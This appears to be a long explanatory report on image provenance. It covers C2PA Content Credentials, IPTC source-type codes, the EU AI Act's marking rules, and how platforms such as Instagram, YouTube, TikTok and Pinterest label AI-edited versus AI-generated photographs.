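A broken manifest can affect what a reader sees. C2PA advises software not to display information from a file that failed validation. Software that displays it anyway must warn that the data is not valid and that neither the original signer nor the signer of the new file vouches for it. This applies even if the camera's record of the photographer's location and the time is accurate, and validation failed only because someone cropped the picture in a program that did not update the manifest. The desk's software may also leave the failed manifest out of the new file if its user or settings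 direct it to. The reader could then learn that a check failed without being able to see the record it concerned.

### What the signature covers and what the signer vouches for

A validator checks gathered assertions the same way as created ones, although C2PA attributes only the created ones to the signer. If someone alters a gathered caption after signing, validation fails, but passing validation does not make the signer responsible for what the caption says.

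The same distinction applies to ordinary metadata. Even if the hash covers those fields, as C2PA advises, the signer does not vouch for their accuracy. The signer vouches for a camera's GPS position only if the camera repeats it in a created assertion. The position in the news photo could therefore have any of four statuses, and a reader's software might display them all the same way.

| Where the GPS position is | Does validation fail if someone changes it? | Does C2PA attribute it to the signer? |
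|---|---|---|
| Created assertion | Yes | Yes |
| Gathered assertion | Yes | No |
| Ordinary metadata, inside the hash | Yes | No |
| Ordinary metadata, outside the hash | No | No |

The last row is possible because of exclusion ranges, stretches of the file that the hash skips. The standard needs at least one because a JPEG must hold its manifests in the same file that the hash describes, ahead of the image data. The manifest contains the hash, so a hash that covered the manifest would have to cover itself. The signing program therefore records where the range starts and how long it is. In one of C2PA's examples, the range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long, so hashing resumes at byte 14,173.

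Someone could change the file within a gap without breaking the hash, so C2PA allows only manifests, padding and ordinary metadata there. The validator must reject the manifest if the gap around the manifests contains anything else. The signing program is responsible for choosing gaps in which no possible content could materially affect how people interpret the file. C2PA still warns that some combinations of gaps and padding may let an attacker insert data that affects how software presents the file, and it prefers a single gap where possible.

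C2PA says little about why signers may leave ordinary metadata out of the hash, but the rule is clearly useful to newsrooms, where desks and archives add captions and keywords long after a picture is finished. Without an exclusion, correcting a misspelt name in those fields would break the hard binding. C2PA's examples of metadata a signer could exclude include an unverified user name and, more surprisingly, the image's rotation. Changing a rotation field can turn a picture on its side, which fits poorly with the rule that excluded data must not affect interpretation.

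When a file has such extra gaps, the validator reports an informational code, and the file can still be valid. Whether readers learn about the gaps depends on the software that displays the result.

### Knowing the signer

C2PA responds to all these limits by basing trust on the signer. In its guide to the standard, it explains that people decide what to trust from the signer's identity and the information in the record. The specification's trust model covers only the signer's identity. Readers decide whether the assertions are true, and may use other evidence as well.

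This division of work is reasonable between people who know each other. A picture editor who has bought photos from an agency for ten years learns something valuable from a signature showing that a file passed through the agency's system unaltered. Most readers have no such history with the signer, which they see as a device or program. C2PA's own examples include one named "Joe's Photo Editor", version 2.0.

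Critics worry about how such a reader will interpret the word "valid". *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns that C2PA may mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too early. C2PA's own display guidance shows how this could happen without an attack. It describes four levels of detail, the first of which shows only that Content Credentials are present and whether they passed the cryptographic checks. The signer's name and the list of edits need not appear until the reader asks for more. Someone who stops at the first level sees that the checks succeeded, but not what they covered or whose claims the history relies on.

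C2PA is right that its specification does not promise truth, but critics are also right that this disclaimer doesn't reach someone looking at a picture on a phone. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to verify images and video, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a better approach, which is to ask which specific claim a piece of evidence can support. A valid manifest can support a claim about chain of custody, meaning who handled the file, without showing that the pictured event took place. A valid signed history can also omit the event in dispute. Jia and colleagues add that the strength of the evidence should match the consequences of acting on it. By that standard, a trusted chain from a known agency is enough to publish a routine picture of a flood, but the newspaper needs the original if someone accuses the agency of cropping out a knife.

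### Proving the edit itself

Cryptographers have proposed a way to check an edit without relying on the news desk's word. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For the news photo, the desk would prove that it has a file signed by the camera and that cropping this file at the stated coordinates gives exactly the published picture. The published picture, the camera's public key and the coordinates would be public, but the original would stay private. A reader's software would check the proof and reject a false statement about the crop.

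Naveh and Tromer built an early version in *PhotoProof* (2016). A developer chooses which edits to permit. Each permitted edit produces a new image with a new proof, and a later editor can extend the chain without access to the original. The prototype covered edits such as cropping, rotation, and changes of brightness and contrast. It worked on images of 128 by 128 pixels and took about five minutes to produce each proof. The camera's file in the example has nearly 1,500 times as many pixels.

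Proving the crop itself takes little computation, since a crop only copies pixels. Most of the computation goes into showing that the hidden original is the file the camera signed, which means recomputing its hash inside the proof, including the parts that the crop removed. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) addresses this with a proof system designed for signatures on large amounts of data. It handled edits including cropping, resizing, blurring and conversion to grayscale on images of 30 megapixels, or 90 megabytes uncompressed, the size of a real press photo. With a signer of limited computing power, such as a camera, a proof took under an hour and cost about 54 US cents in rented computing. With a more powerful signer that did more of the work in advance, it took under three minutes and cost about 13 cents. In both cases anyone could check the proof in less than a second.

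Two later systems were designed for ordinary computers. *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025) splits the computation into many small repeated steps and proves edits to 33-megapixel images with about 10 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. *Trust Nobody* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim, and its subtitle describes proofs for edited photos "with your laptop".

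These edits cover much of what a picture desk does every day, and an hour's wait would be acceptable for a contest entry, though not for breaking news. Fitting the proofs into Content Credentials is harder. C2PA allows only three hash functions for hard bindings, all from the SHA-2 family, which are slow to recompute inside a proof. *VerITAS* gets its speed partly by having the signer use a different kind of hash. A camera maker could add a second hash in a custom assertion, where C2PA does not restrict the choice, and an editing program could store the proof the same way. But C2PA 2.3 has no standard assertion for proofs of edits, and an ordinary validator would confirm only that the custom assertion was intact, without checking the proof.

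A proof applies to exact pixel values, which change slightly when a website recompresses the picture for publication. The website would have to prove its recompression too, once for every size of the picture it serves.

Generative edits are much harder to prove than crops. A crop follows a short rule, while a generative tool computes the new pixels with a very large number of multiplications inside a neural network, and a proof would have to account for all of them. Even a successful proof would show only that a particular model produced these pixels from this photo. That would confirm the edit's label, but it would not make the edit routine, because no calculation can establish that the invented part of the picture matches the scene.

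It would be easier, and perhaps more useful, to prove only that the rest of the picture is unchanged. In C2PA's example, removing a tree affects a rectangle covering about 1.3 per cent of the desk's picture. Proving that the other 98.7 per cent matches the camera's file would require no work on the neural network, only the same copying that makes a crop easy to prove. Readers would then know that the AI tool had changed nothing outside the outline, whereas today they have to trust that the signer drew the outline honestly.

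None of these proofs would settle an argument about the knife. The papers describe keeping the original private as an advantage, and it is one for a photographer protecting a source. But a reader who wants to know what was outside the crop would learn only that the crop was genuine.

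## Where is the line between an AI-assisted edit and an AI-made image?

A validator can confirm that nobody has altered the record of an AI edit, but someone still has to decide how to label the picture. For those labels, C2PA relies largely on a short list of codes from IPTC.

### Codes for where a picture came from

Each code in IPTC's *Digital Source Type* vocabulary has a fixed identifier, which software writes into the file, and a human-readable name and definition, which IPTC sometimes revises. Seven codes in the current version matter most for an edited photograph.

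| Identifier | Current name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | Digital capture sampled from real life | "captured from a real-life source using a digital camera or digital recording device" |
| computationalCapture | Multi-frame computational capture sampled from real life | Several frames of a real scene, merged automatically "using digital signal processing techniques and/or non-generative AI" |
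| humanEdits | Human-edited media | "Augmentation, correction or enhancement by one or more humans using non-generative tools" |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | Algorithmically-altered media | "Modification or correction by algorithm without changing the main content of the media", started or set up by a person |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Edited using Generative AI | "Augmentation, correction or enhancement using a Generative AI model" |
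| compositeSynthetic | Composite including generative AI elements | "Mix or composite of several elements, at least one of which is Generative AI" |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Created using Generative AI | "Digital media created algorithmically using an Artificial Intelligence model trained on captured content" |

These definitions mostly sort pictures by the type of tool, and only the fourth refers to how much the picture changed. When a phone merges several exposures into one HDR picture, the result is a computational capture even if the phone uses AI, as long as the AI is not generative. IPTC's examples of algorithmic alteration are sharpening and noise reduction. Its examples of generative editing are inpainting, which fills an area inside the frame, and outpainting, which extends the picture beyond its edges.

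The IPTC vocabulary once had a code, minorHumanEdits, for slight corrections by a person, such as retouching a magazine photo. IPTC retired it in September 2024 in favour of humanEdits, which covers corrections of any size. The vocabulary has never had a code for minor generative edits.

The generative editing code has also become broader. IPTC added it in July 2023 because its existing code for synthetic composites was not specific enough for inpainting and outpainting. The original entry, IPTC's *Composite with trained algorithmic media* (2023), described combining AI-made media with other media. IPTC revised the entry in September 2024 to cover correction and enhancement as well, though the identifier still contains the word "composite". If a generative model cleans up grainy shadows in a photo, the result fits the new definition but hardly fits the old one.

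### The same code in different places

A code for generative AI can appear in the manifests of both edited photographs and wholly generated images, but its position in the chain distinguishes them. In a wholly generated image, the first manifest opens with c2pa.created and the code trainedAlgorithmicMedia. In the edited news photo, a generative code appears only later, in the desk's manifest.

The reverse case can also mislead software. When a person retouches an AI-made image by hand, C2PA advises the program to write c2pa.opened and then an edit with the code humanEdits. The active manifest then contains no AI code, so a website that read only that manifest would describe a generated flood as human-edited media. A website that searched the whole chain of manifests for any generative code would catch the generated flood, but it would also flag a real flood photo from which an editor had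 removed a twig with an AI tool. To tell the two apart, software has to find the oldest manifest and read its first action.

That manifest may be missing, because publishers can drop earlier records. As a partial remedy, C2PA allows a program that prunes or summarises part of the history to put a source-type code on the ingredient, preserving the main fact about AI from the omitted records. But the field takes only one code, so if those records covered a camera capture, some noise reduction and the removal of a tree, the program has to choose a single code for all three.

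C2PA's own examples show how a code can mislead. Its white paper reserves trainedAlgorithmicMedia for pictures that a model made entirely, without existing media as the main input. Yet its example of a generative tool enhancing an existing file pairs c2pa.enhanced with that code. A program that copied the example would attach "Created using Generative AI" to a photograph that it had only sharpened. The white paper's example of removing a tree uses a more accurate code, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. The code in the first example could be read as describing only what the tool contributed, but a website that displayed just the code's name would still give readers a false description of the photograph.

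The codes also appear outside Content Credentials, in a photo's ordinary metadata. Google Search began reading the generative editing code there in July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024). In ordinary metadata, the code describes the whole file, without a list of actions showing what the AI did.

### From a speck to a sky

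Suppose one editor uses a generative tool to remove a speck of dust 20 pixels across from a 4000 by 3000 pixel photograph, and another uses the same tool to replace the sky, which fills the top 40 per cent of the frame. The first edit affects about 400 pixels and the second 4.8 million, or 12,000 times as many. The tool can truthfully record both edits as c2pa.edited with the code compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, which would make the two entries identical.

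Only the optional region and description could distinguish them, and software makers decide whether to fill those in. In *c2pa 0.79.4*, a 2026-era version of Adobe's open-source library for reading and writing manifests, even the source type code is optional for an action. According to a comment in the code, if the scope of a change is unknown, "it should be assumed that anything might have changed". A program that follows this advice would have to treat the dust removal as a possible replacement of the whole scene.

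The library's ready-made list of action names includes c2pa.edited and c2pa.filtered but not c2pa.enhanced, which a developer has to type in as text. A developer using that list for an AI noise-reduction tool might well choose c2pa.edited, which C2PA classes as a change to the picture's meaning.

Even a complete record of the edited region would not show how misleading the edit was. The AI-made vehicle in C2PA's example covers about 13.5 per cent of the frame, roughly ten times the share of the removed tree, and is probably the more serious edit. But noise reduction can change almost every pixel without changing the scene, while erasing a distant drone 30 pixels across affects less than a hundredth of one per cent of the desk's picture. A label that appeared only for edits above a certain size would flag the noise reduction and miss the erased drone.

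### The European Union's test

The distinction now has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since August 2, 2026. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generative system, usually the company that makes it, to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market before August had until December 2 to comply. Article 50(4) requires professional users of such systems to label deep fakes visibly. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry.

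The marking rule exempts AI systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material the user supplies. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines interpreting the rule, published on July 20, define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes beyond that if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent".

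This is close to C2PA's idea of an editorial transformation, which concerns meaning and intent but not style. Including style is awkward for photographs, because converting a colour picture to black and white plainly changes its style, yet the Commission lists both this and the colouring of black-and-white pictures as exempt edits.

The rest of the Commission's list would be familiar on a picture desk. It includes minor crops, small corrections of colour and brightness, sharpening, levelling a horizon, and removing dust spots or red-eye. Blurring faces is exempt too. Several of these have a counterpart among the edits that require a mark:

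| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Lightening, darkening and standard contrast adjustment | Extreme changes to light or contrast that alter the message |
| Deleting or obscuring the background | Removing people or objects in a way that changes meaning and substance |
| Removing red-eye | Replacing a face or substantially changing it |

The middle row is the hardest to apply because deleting a photo's background can remove something trivial, such as the kitchen table behind a product, or something important, such as the police at a protest.

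The exemption applies to the edit, not the program. If a program can both generate a picture of a street and reduce noise in a photo, its maker has to mark the generated picture but not the cleaned-up photo. This is sensible, but it requires a judgement that software can rarely make. The Commission expects each case to be assessed individually, while the maker of an editing program sees neither the caption nor the event. A generative eraser works the same way whether it removes a stranger from behind a wedding couple or a minister from beside a disgraced banker.

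Makers could respond by marking every use of the eraser, since they risk a fine for leaving out a required mark and the exemption doesn't forbid unnecessary ones. The Commission's quality requirements weigh slightly against this, because a reliable marking system must accurately distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from everything else. A company that marked every dust removal might have trouble meeting that requirement.

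The line may also move again. The European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on May 8. The final version, released ten weeks later, broadened the exceptions to the marking rule, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted. One of the new exceptions was AI translation of text.

### What a mark has to contain

The mark the law requires is much simpler than an edit history. The Commission states that providers need not record a full provenance chain, although they may use provenance methods to comply. Content that mixes human and AI work also counts as synthetic, so a real photo with one significant AI alteration is in the same legal category for marking as an image made from a text prompt.

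A voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), sets out technical measures for meeting the duty. For most content, it calls for an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata, which must record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits this description, although the code does not name it. The code's measure on the transparency of provenance information is optional, so a company can adopt Content Credentials to satisfy the code and still record little more than the fact that AI was involved.

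WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked for stronger rules on the integrity of the provenance chain while the code was still a draft. It also asked for stronger privacy protection, arguing that people dispute what counts as personal data in signed metadata. The two requests conflict to some extent, since a fuller history can reveal more about the person who took or edited the picture.

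The EU offers three icons for visible labels, reading "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" and just "AI". PPC Land reports that in user tests, versions with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable than the icon alone. Among pictures, only deep fakes require a visible label. To qualify, a picture must resemble real or plausible people, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The editor's intention does not matter. If a newspaper used AI to remove a policeman from a riot photo, the picture would probably qualify even if the newspaper had only wanted a tidier composition.

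### Three edits compared

Denoising, the removal of a bystander and the filling of a cropped edge show how far IPTC's codes and the EU's test diverge.

| Edit | IPTC code | EU marking duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI noise reduction | algorithmicallyEnhanced, or the generative editing code if the model is generative | None, unless the meaning or substance changes |
| Removing a bystander with a generative tool | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Only if the removal changes meaning and substance |
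| Filling in a cropped edge with a generative tool | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Normally none |

IPTC's code for a denoised photo depends on the type of model used, which a photographer may not know and a viewer cannot see. Two programs could produce nearly identical clean pictures and have to give them different codes. The EU's exemption depends on the result, which works better for ordinary grain but is harder to judge when the noise hides something important. If a generative model turned a smeared number plate into a sharp but wrong one, the edit would have changed the substance of the photo and the exemption would no longer apply, even though the software would still have recorded noise reduction.

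Removing a stranger from the edge of the beach in a holiday snapshot probably changes nothing that matters, and the EU doesn't require a mark for it. The same edit needs a mark when the photo is offered as evidence of who attended a meeting, although IPTC's code is the same in both cases.

Neither approach catches the same edit when it is made without AI. If an editor removes the attendee with a cloning tool that uses no AI, the right code is humanEdits, and Article 50(2) does not apply. World Press Photo would reject the picture whichever tool the editor used, which makes its rule more useful to a viewer who wants to know who was in the room.

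IPTC and the Commission disagree most clearly about filling in a cropped edge. IPTC names outpainting as a typical generative edit, while the Commission lists completing image edges and filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio as minor alterations.

Levelling a horizon that tilts by two degrees leaves empty wedges around the frame for AI to fill, but they cover only about 2 per cent of a 6000 by 4000 pixel photo. Changing the aspect ratio can require AI to fill much more. To fit the desk's 4000 by 3000 pixel picture into a 16:9 space on a website without cropping it, a program would have to widen it to about 5333 pixels, and a quarter of the finished picture would be AI-made. If the new area showed only more sky and pavement, the program's maker could reasonably leave the picture unmarked under the guidelines.

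Two edits that are each exempt can also be deceptive when combined. In the photo of the policeman and the man with a knife, an editor could crop out the man and then use a generative tool to fill the missing part of the frame with empty street. The guidelines treat minor cropping and edge completion as harmless, but the edited photo would show the policeman threatening no one. Under the Commission's general test, it would need a mark because its meaning has changed. Software that checked each edit separately against the list of examples would miss that change.

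A manifest that outlined the new strip and included a thumbnail of the wide frame could expose the change, but Article 50(2) doesn't require either.

### The case against a yes-or-no label

Photographers objected on similar grounds when Meta labelled real photographs as AI-made. A label that shows only that someone used AI gives the same warning about a cleaned-up shadow and an invented crowd. Suppose a website publishes 1,000 photos in a week. Generative tools have removed noise or dust from 400 of them, and someone has used AI to mislead in another 10. A yes-or-no label would appear on 410 photos, only 10 of them deceptive. Readers would soon ignore the label or distrust 400 honest photos. Photos falsified by hand would have no label, which might make them look more trustworthy than the honest photos that had one.

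The Commission acknowledges a related risk in its guidance on chatbots, where it warns that people may stop noticing disclosures that appear too often.

Supporters of disclosure argue that viewers are entitled to the information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. On this view, even a harmless edit should be disclosed, because viewers may care about it for reasons the editor did not anticipate. Another argument is practical. Software can reliably record that it ran a generative model, but whether an edit changed a photo's meaning is a matter of opinion. The editor is often the first to judge, and one who removes a bystander will usually believe the bystander was unimportant.

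That second argument is strong, but it supports a complete record more than a prominent label. The EU has not adopted the broad principle in Virkkunen's remark, since its guidelines let a colourised photograph circulate unmarked even though AI has altered every part of it. Editing software could record every generative edit, including its location in the image and a description, and a website could show a warning only for edits that add, remove or replace something in the scene. A reader who disagreed with the website's judgement could check the record. C2PA's format already has optional fields for the location and description of an edit, but the EU's rules do not require software makers to fill them in.

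## Why have platforms labelled real photographs as AI-made?

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts in May 2024. Within weeks, photographers were finding it on pictures they had taken with a camera. In most of the cases that anyone traced, the photographer had used an AI tool for a repair, the editing program had accurately recorded this in the file, and Instagram had treated the record as if it described the whole picture.

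### A speck of dust

Meta's labelling policy grew out of a video that involved no AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, looped so that the moment looked inappropriate. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because nobody had altered it with AI. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board recommended labels for AI-altered media that could mislead. The automatic labels that followed depended on signs of AI, so they would have missed that clip.

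Meta looked for signs of AI use in what it called industry-shared signals. It had said in February 2024 that it would read the AI marks defined by the C2PA and IPTC standards. On its help page for the new label, Instagram wrote that the signals covered content "created or edited using third-party AI tools" and that it would label images its systems found to be generated or altered with AI. Labelling AI-edited images along with AI-generated ones was therefore Meta's written policy, not a software fault.

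One of the first complaints came from the photographer Peter Yan, who asked the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, why his real photo of Mount Fuji had been labelled "Made with AI". Yan said he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop, but he had in fact used a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024). World Press Photo would not accept that edit, but few people would say it made the photo AI-generated.

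PetaPixel, a photography news site, tested how Instagram labels edited photographs. Its staff used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny speck from a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul, then posted the result, which Instagram labelled "Made with AI". When they removed the same speck with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or the Clone Stamp, the photograph looked the same, but Instagram applied no label.

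Instagram and Threads also labelled a photograph by Matt Suess, a blend of several frames of a sunrise in Canyonlands National Park, after he used Generative Fill on a dust spot. Suess told the columnist Dave Lee that the label gave an ordinary viewer "the impression the whole thing was a prompt". PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes how a photographer named Paré got the label after running real pictures through an AI noise-reduction program. Screenshots of the same pictures got no label, which suggests that Instagram was reading data attached to the file and not examining the image.

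In June, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) extended the test to other tools.

| Instagram applied "Made with AI" | Instagram applied no label |
|---|---|
| Generative Fill in Photoshop | Generative Remove in Lightroom and Camera Raw |
| Generative Expand in Photoshop | Sky Replacement and Neural Filters in Photoshop |
| Images generated with DALL-E, Adobe Firefly and Meta's own generator | Adobe's AI noise reduction and Super Resolution |
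| | Images generated with the online version of Stable Diffusion |

Instagram labelled a photograph from which one speck had been removed, but not a photograph with a new sky or an entirely synthetic image. Generative Remove uses the same Firefly technology as Generative Fill, yet PetaPixel found C2PA information in the files edited with Generative Fill and none in those edited with Generative Remove. Adobe was still offering Generative Remove as an early-access feature and said it would attach Content Credentials once the feature became generally available. The label depended on what the software had recorded about an edit, so photographers whose tools recorded edits accurately were worse off than those whose tools recorded nothing.

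### How a detailed record became one label

Mosseri explained the false labels by saying that Instagram was "just respecting the file's mark" (quoted in TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*), and conceded that the result was frustrating. His explanation is only half right, because the mark on Suess's photograph recorded that the photographer had used AI at one step, while the "Made with AI" label suggested that AI had made the whole image.

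The label left out two kinds of information, and the responsibility for each is different. The first is whether a model generated the picture or edited it. A C2PA record holds this in its opening action and in the code for the picture's source, so Meta had it and discarded it. The second is how much the edit changed. When PetaPixel used Generative Fill to replace a dog with a kitten, Instagram gave that picture the same label as the one with dust removed. Meta could not simply have read the extent of the edit from the file, because the location and description of an edit are optional fields.

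Andy Parsons, who leads the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, told PetaPixel that platforms should label an image AI-made only if it is wholly generated, and should let viewers open the full record of anything else. PetaPixel instead proposed a label verifying that a picture has not been edited. This would protect photographers from being accused of using AI, but few could use it because almost every published photograph has had some editing.

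In July 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" because the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", as Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes the company. The new label no longer said that a picture was made with AI, but viewers could not tell from it whether AI had made the picture or only edited it. The text behind the badge read "Content in this post may have been modified with AI", according to eMarketer's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

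Meta made a more useful change in September. An update to its *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (2024) announced that the label would move to the post's menu where Meta's systems detected that AI tools had only modified the content. Generated images would keep the visible label. Meta also described the episode to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that collects case studies from technology companies. According to the Partnership's summary, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta discovered that even minor AI edits were triggering the label, which surprised many creators, and chose new wording to cover both made and edited content. The summary treats the problem mainly as one of context and wording, whereas photographers had made the more basic complaint that the label was false.

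Moving the notice solved most of the photographers' problem by weakening the warning for everyone else. If an editor used a generative tool to erase a policeman from a photograph of a riot, the notice would appear in the same menu as it would if the tool had only removed a speck of dust.

Few people read an explanation that they have to tap a label to see. During 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted over 1 trillion views of "AI info" labels on Instagram and over 60 million clicks or similar actions, or about six for every 100,000 views. On Facebook, it counted over 380 billion views and over 26 million such actions, or about seven for every 100,000. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, so many of these viewers may not have noticed it.

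Meta distinguishes more finely between edits when advertisers make them with its own generative tools. According to Meta's help page for advertisers, resizing an image or correcting its colour with those tools adds no AI notice to the ad, while a material edit does. The notice normally sits in a menu, but appears next to the word "Sponsored" if the image includes a photorealistic AI-generated person. Meta can apply these rules because it knows which of its tools the advertiser used and for what. A photograph from someone else's program comes with only the information that program recorded.

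### Meta's rules in 2026

Before December 2026, Meta's general help page kept the division made in 2024 between content created by AI and content modified by it. Content with signals of AI creation got a visible "AI info" label, and content with signals of AI modification got an entry under the post's options. Meta acknowledged on the page that a program using AI to change a picture's size or colour may leave such a signal. Users had to label realistic video and audio themselves, but not images.

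Users were still complaining in September 2026. The AI news aggregator gen-ai.news reported in *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) that photographs edited with ordinary tools, including the background remover in the design program Canva, were getting an "AI Content" label while obviously synthetic images went unlabelled. *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, described the same pattern. Gen-ai.news suspected that Meta's system was again reading metadata or traces of processing, which may be right, but neither report establishes what happened in each file. A product seller who deleted a background could still have received the label, even though the EU's guidelines exempt that edit from marking.

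On December 2, 2026, Meta extended its rules to images, requiring creators on Instagram and Facebook to label realistic AI-generated pictures. Minimally edited images need no label. Meta limits the reach of creators on both services who don't label such pictures (Bell, 2026, *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*). *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly post such content without a label are no longer recommended to new people.

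Instagram conceded that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. Mistakes also have greater consequences than in 2024, when a wrong label embarrassed the photographer. Meta now limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can recover eligibility either by declaring that AI made the content or by requesting a review. A photographer with a real picture of a current news event may find it quicker to make the false declaration than to wait for the review, and Meta's records would then appear to confirm the wrong label.

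### What the other platforms read and show

Four groups of services use a fixed AI label or notice, but they differ in the signals they read and how they treat edited pictures.

| Service | Signals | Words | Edited and generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Facebook, Threads | Metadata marks, creators' declarations, detection by Meta's systems | "AI info" | Visible label for generated content, menu entry for modified content |
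| YouTube | Creators' declarations, YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA data, automatic detection | A notice that content is AI-generated or altered | One label for generated and meaningfully altered content; slight alterations appear only in the description |
| TikTok | Creators' declarations, TikTok's own effects, C2PA data, detection models | "AI-generated" | One label for wholly generated and significantly edited content |
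| Pinterest | IPTC metadata, some C2PA data, automatic detection | "AI modified" | One label for both |

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives the clearest guidance on what counts as minor. It exempts edits that are mainly aesthetic and do not mislead viewers about what happened, such as colour adjustment, background blur, sharpening, upscaling, beauty filters and even an AI-generated backdrop that simulates a moving car. Creators must disclose altered footage of a real event or place. Because this test concerns how viewers understand the scene, it is closer to a newsroom's code than to IPTC's codes. It also relies on uploaders being honest.

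Since May 2026 YouTube has also labelled videos automatically if it detects significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not declared. The Washington Times (2026) reported the change on May 28. Creators can usually change an automatic label they dispute in YouTube Studio, the site's management page, without waiting for a decision. However, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* makes the label permanent where C2PA data indicate that a video is "fully generative AI", and the help page on disclosure extends this to any content containing C2PA metadata. Read literally, the help page would make a mistaken label permanent on a genuine video simply because its maker had kept a signed record. YouTube surely intends the narrower rule, and another of its help pages also refers to credentials indicating that the entire video is AI-made.

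In May 2024, the same month as Meta's launch, TikTok started reading Content Credentials to recognise and label AI content made on other platforms (TikTok, 2024). By November 2025, creators' own labels, detection models and C2PA data had together helped to label over 1.3 billion videos, according to TikTok (2025). The automatic "AI-generated" label applies to content that TikTok identifies as either completely generated or "significantly edited with AI", according to the website GearBriefly (2026). This threshold should exclude a dust repair, but a real scene with one large AI alteration gets the same label as a completely generated one.

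Pinterest's "AI modified" label can understate AI's role. It covers both generated and edited images, according to Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels*, so a wholly generated picture of a kitchen is labelled as if a person made it and AI adjusted it. Pinterest began by using IPTC metadata, as a help text reproduced by IPTC shows, and later added classifiers, which estimate from the image itself whether AI made it. Classifiers can catch AI images that have no metadata, but they can also wrongly flag pictures made without AI.

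Artists describe that second error in 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation*. One, who advertises hand-drawn work, had appealed against the label three times. Pinterest removed it each time, after 24 to 48 hours, but then applied it to the artist's new work. Another, Min Zakuga, found the label on drawings 10 to 13 years old, which predate the image generators in question. A classifier can misjudge photographs as well as drawings, and a signed edit history can correct the mistake only if the platform checks it.

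Content creators fear that false AI labels will lose them money as well as reputation. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026), summarising a Business Insider report, describes such labels on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the newsletter service Substack. Some sponsors prohibit AI in the work they pay for, so a false label can make it look as if a creator has broken a contract.

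### Showing the record instead of a verdict

LinkedIn and some Google services show details from the credentials. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, uses C2PA data to tell users about an image's origin. According to Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, its engineers had to choose which technical details would help and found that subtle changes in wording could change how people interpreted them.

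Google announced in 2024 that its "About this image" panel, available from Google Images, would show whether C2PA data recorded that AI tools had created or edited a picture. Google's messaging app has shown similar information since September 2026. A user holds a finger on a photo, taps "Info" and looks for "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). The app shows the history attached to the file without indicating whether the photo is real. Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* explains the company's view that a label showing only whether someone made or edited an image with AI can undermine people's ability to judge it. Google still recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm.

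This approach avoids false accusations but asks more of viewers. Meta's click counts suggest how few of them will open a panel.

YouTube also has a positive label, "Captured with a camera", which it introduced in October 2024, as PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported. The label appears in a video's expanded description when the file has credentials of C2PA version 2.1 or later from a supporting camera or app. According to YouTube's help page, the label means that the sound and visuals have not been edited. Significant alterations remove it, and so does any step that breaks the chain of provenance, such as saving the file to a phone album that does not support the standard. YouTube warns that a video without the label has not necessarily been altered.

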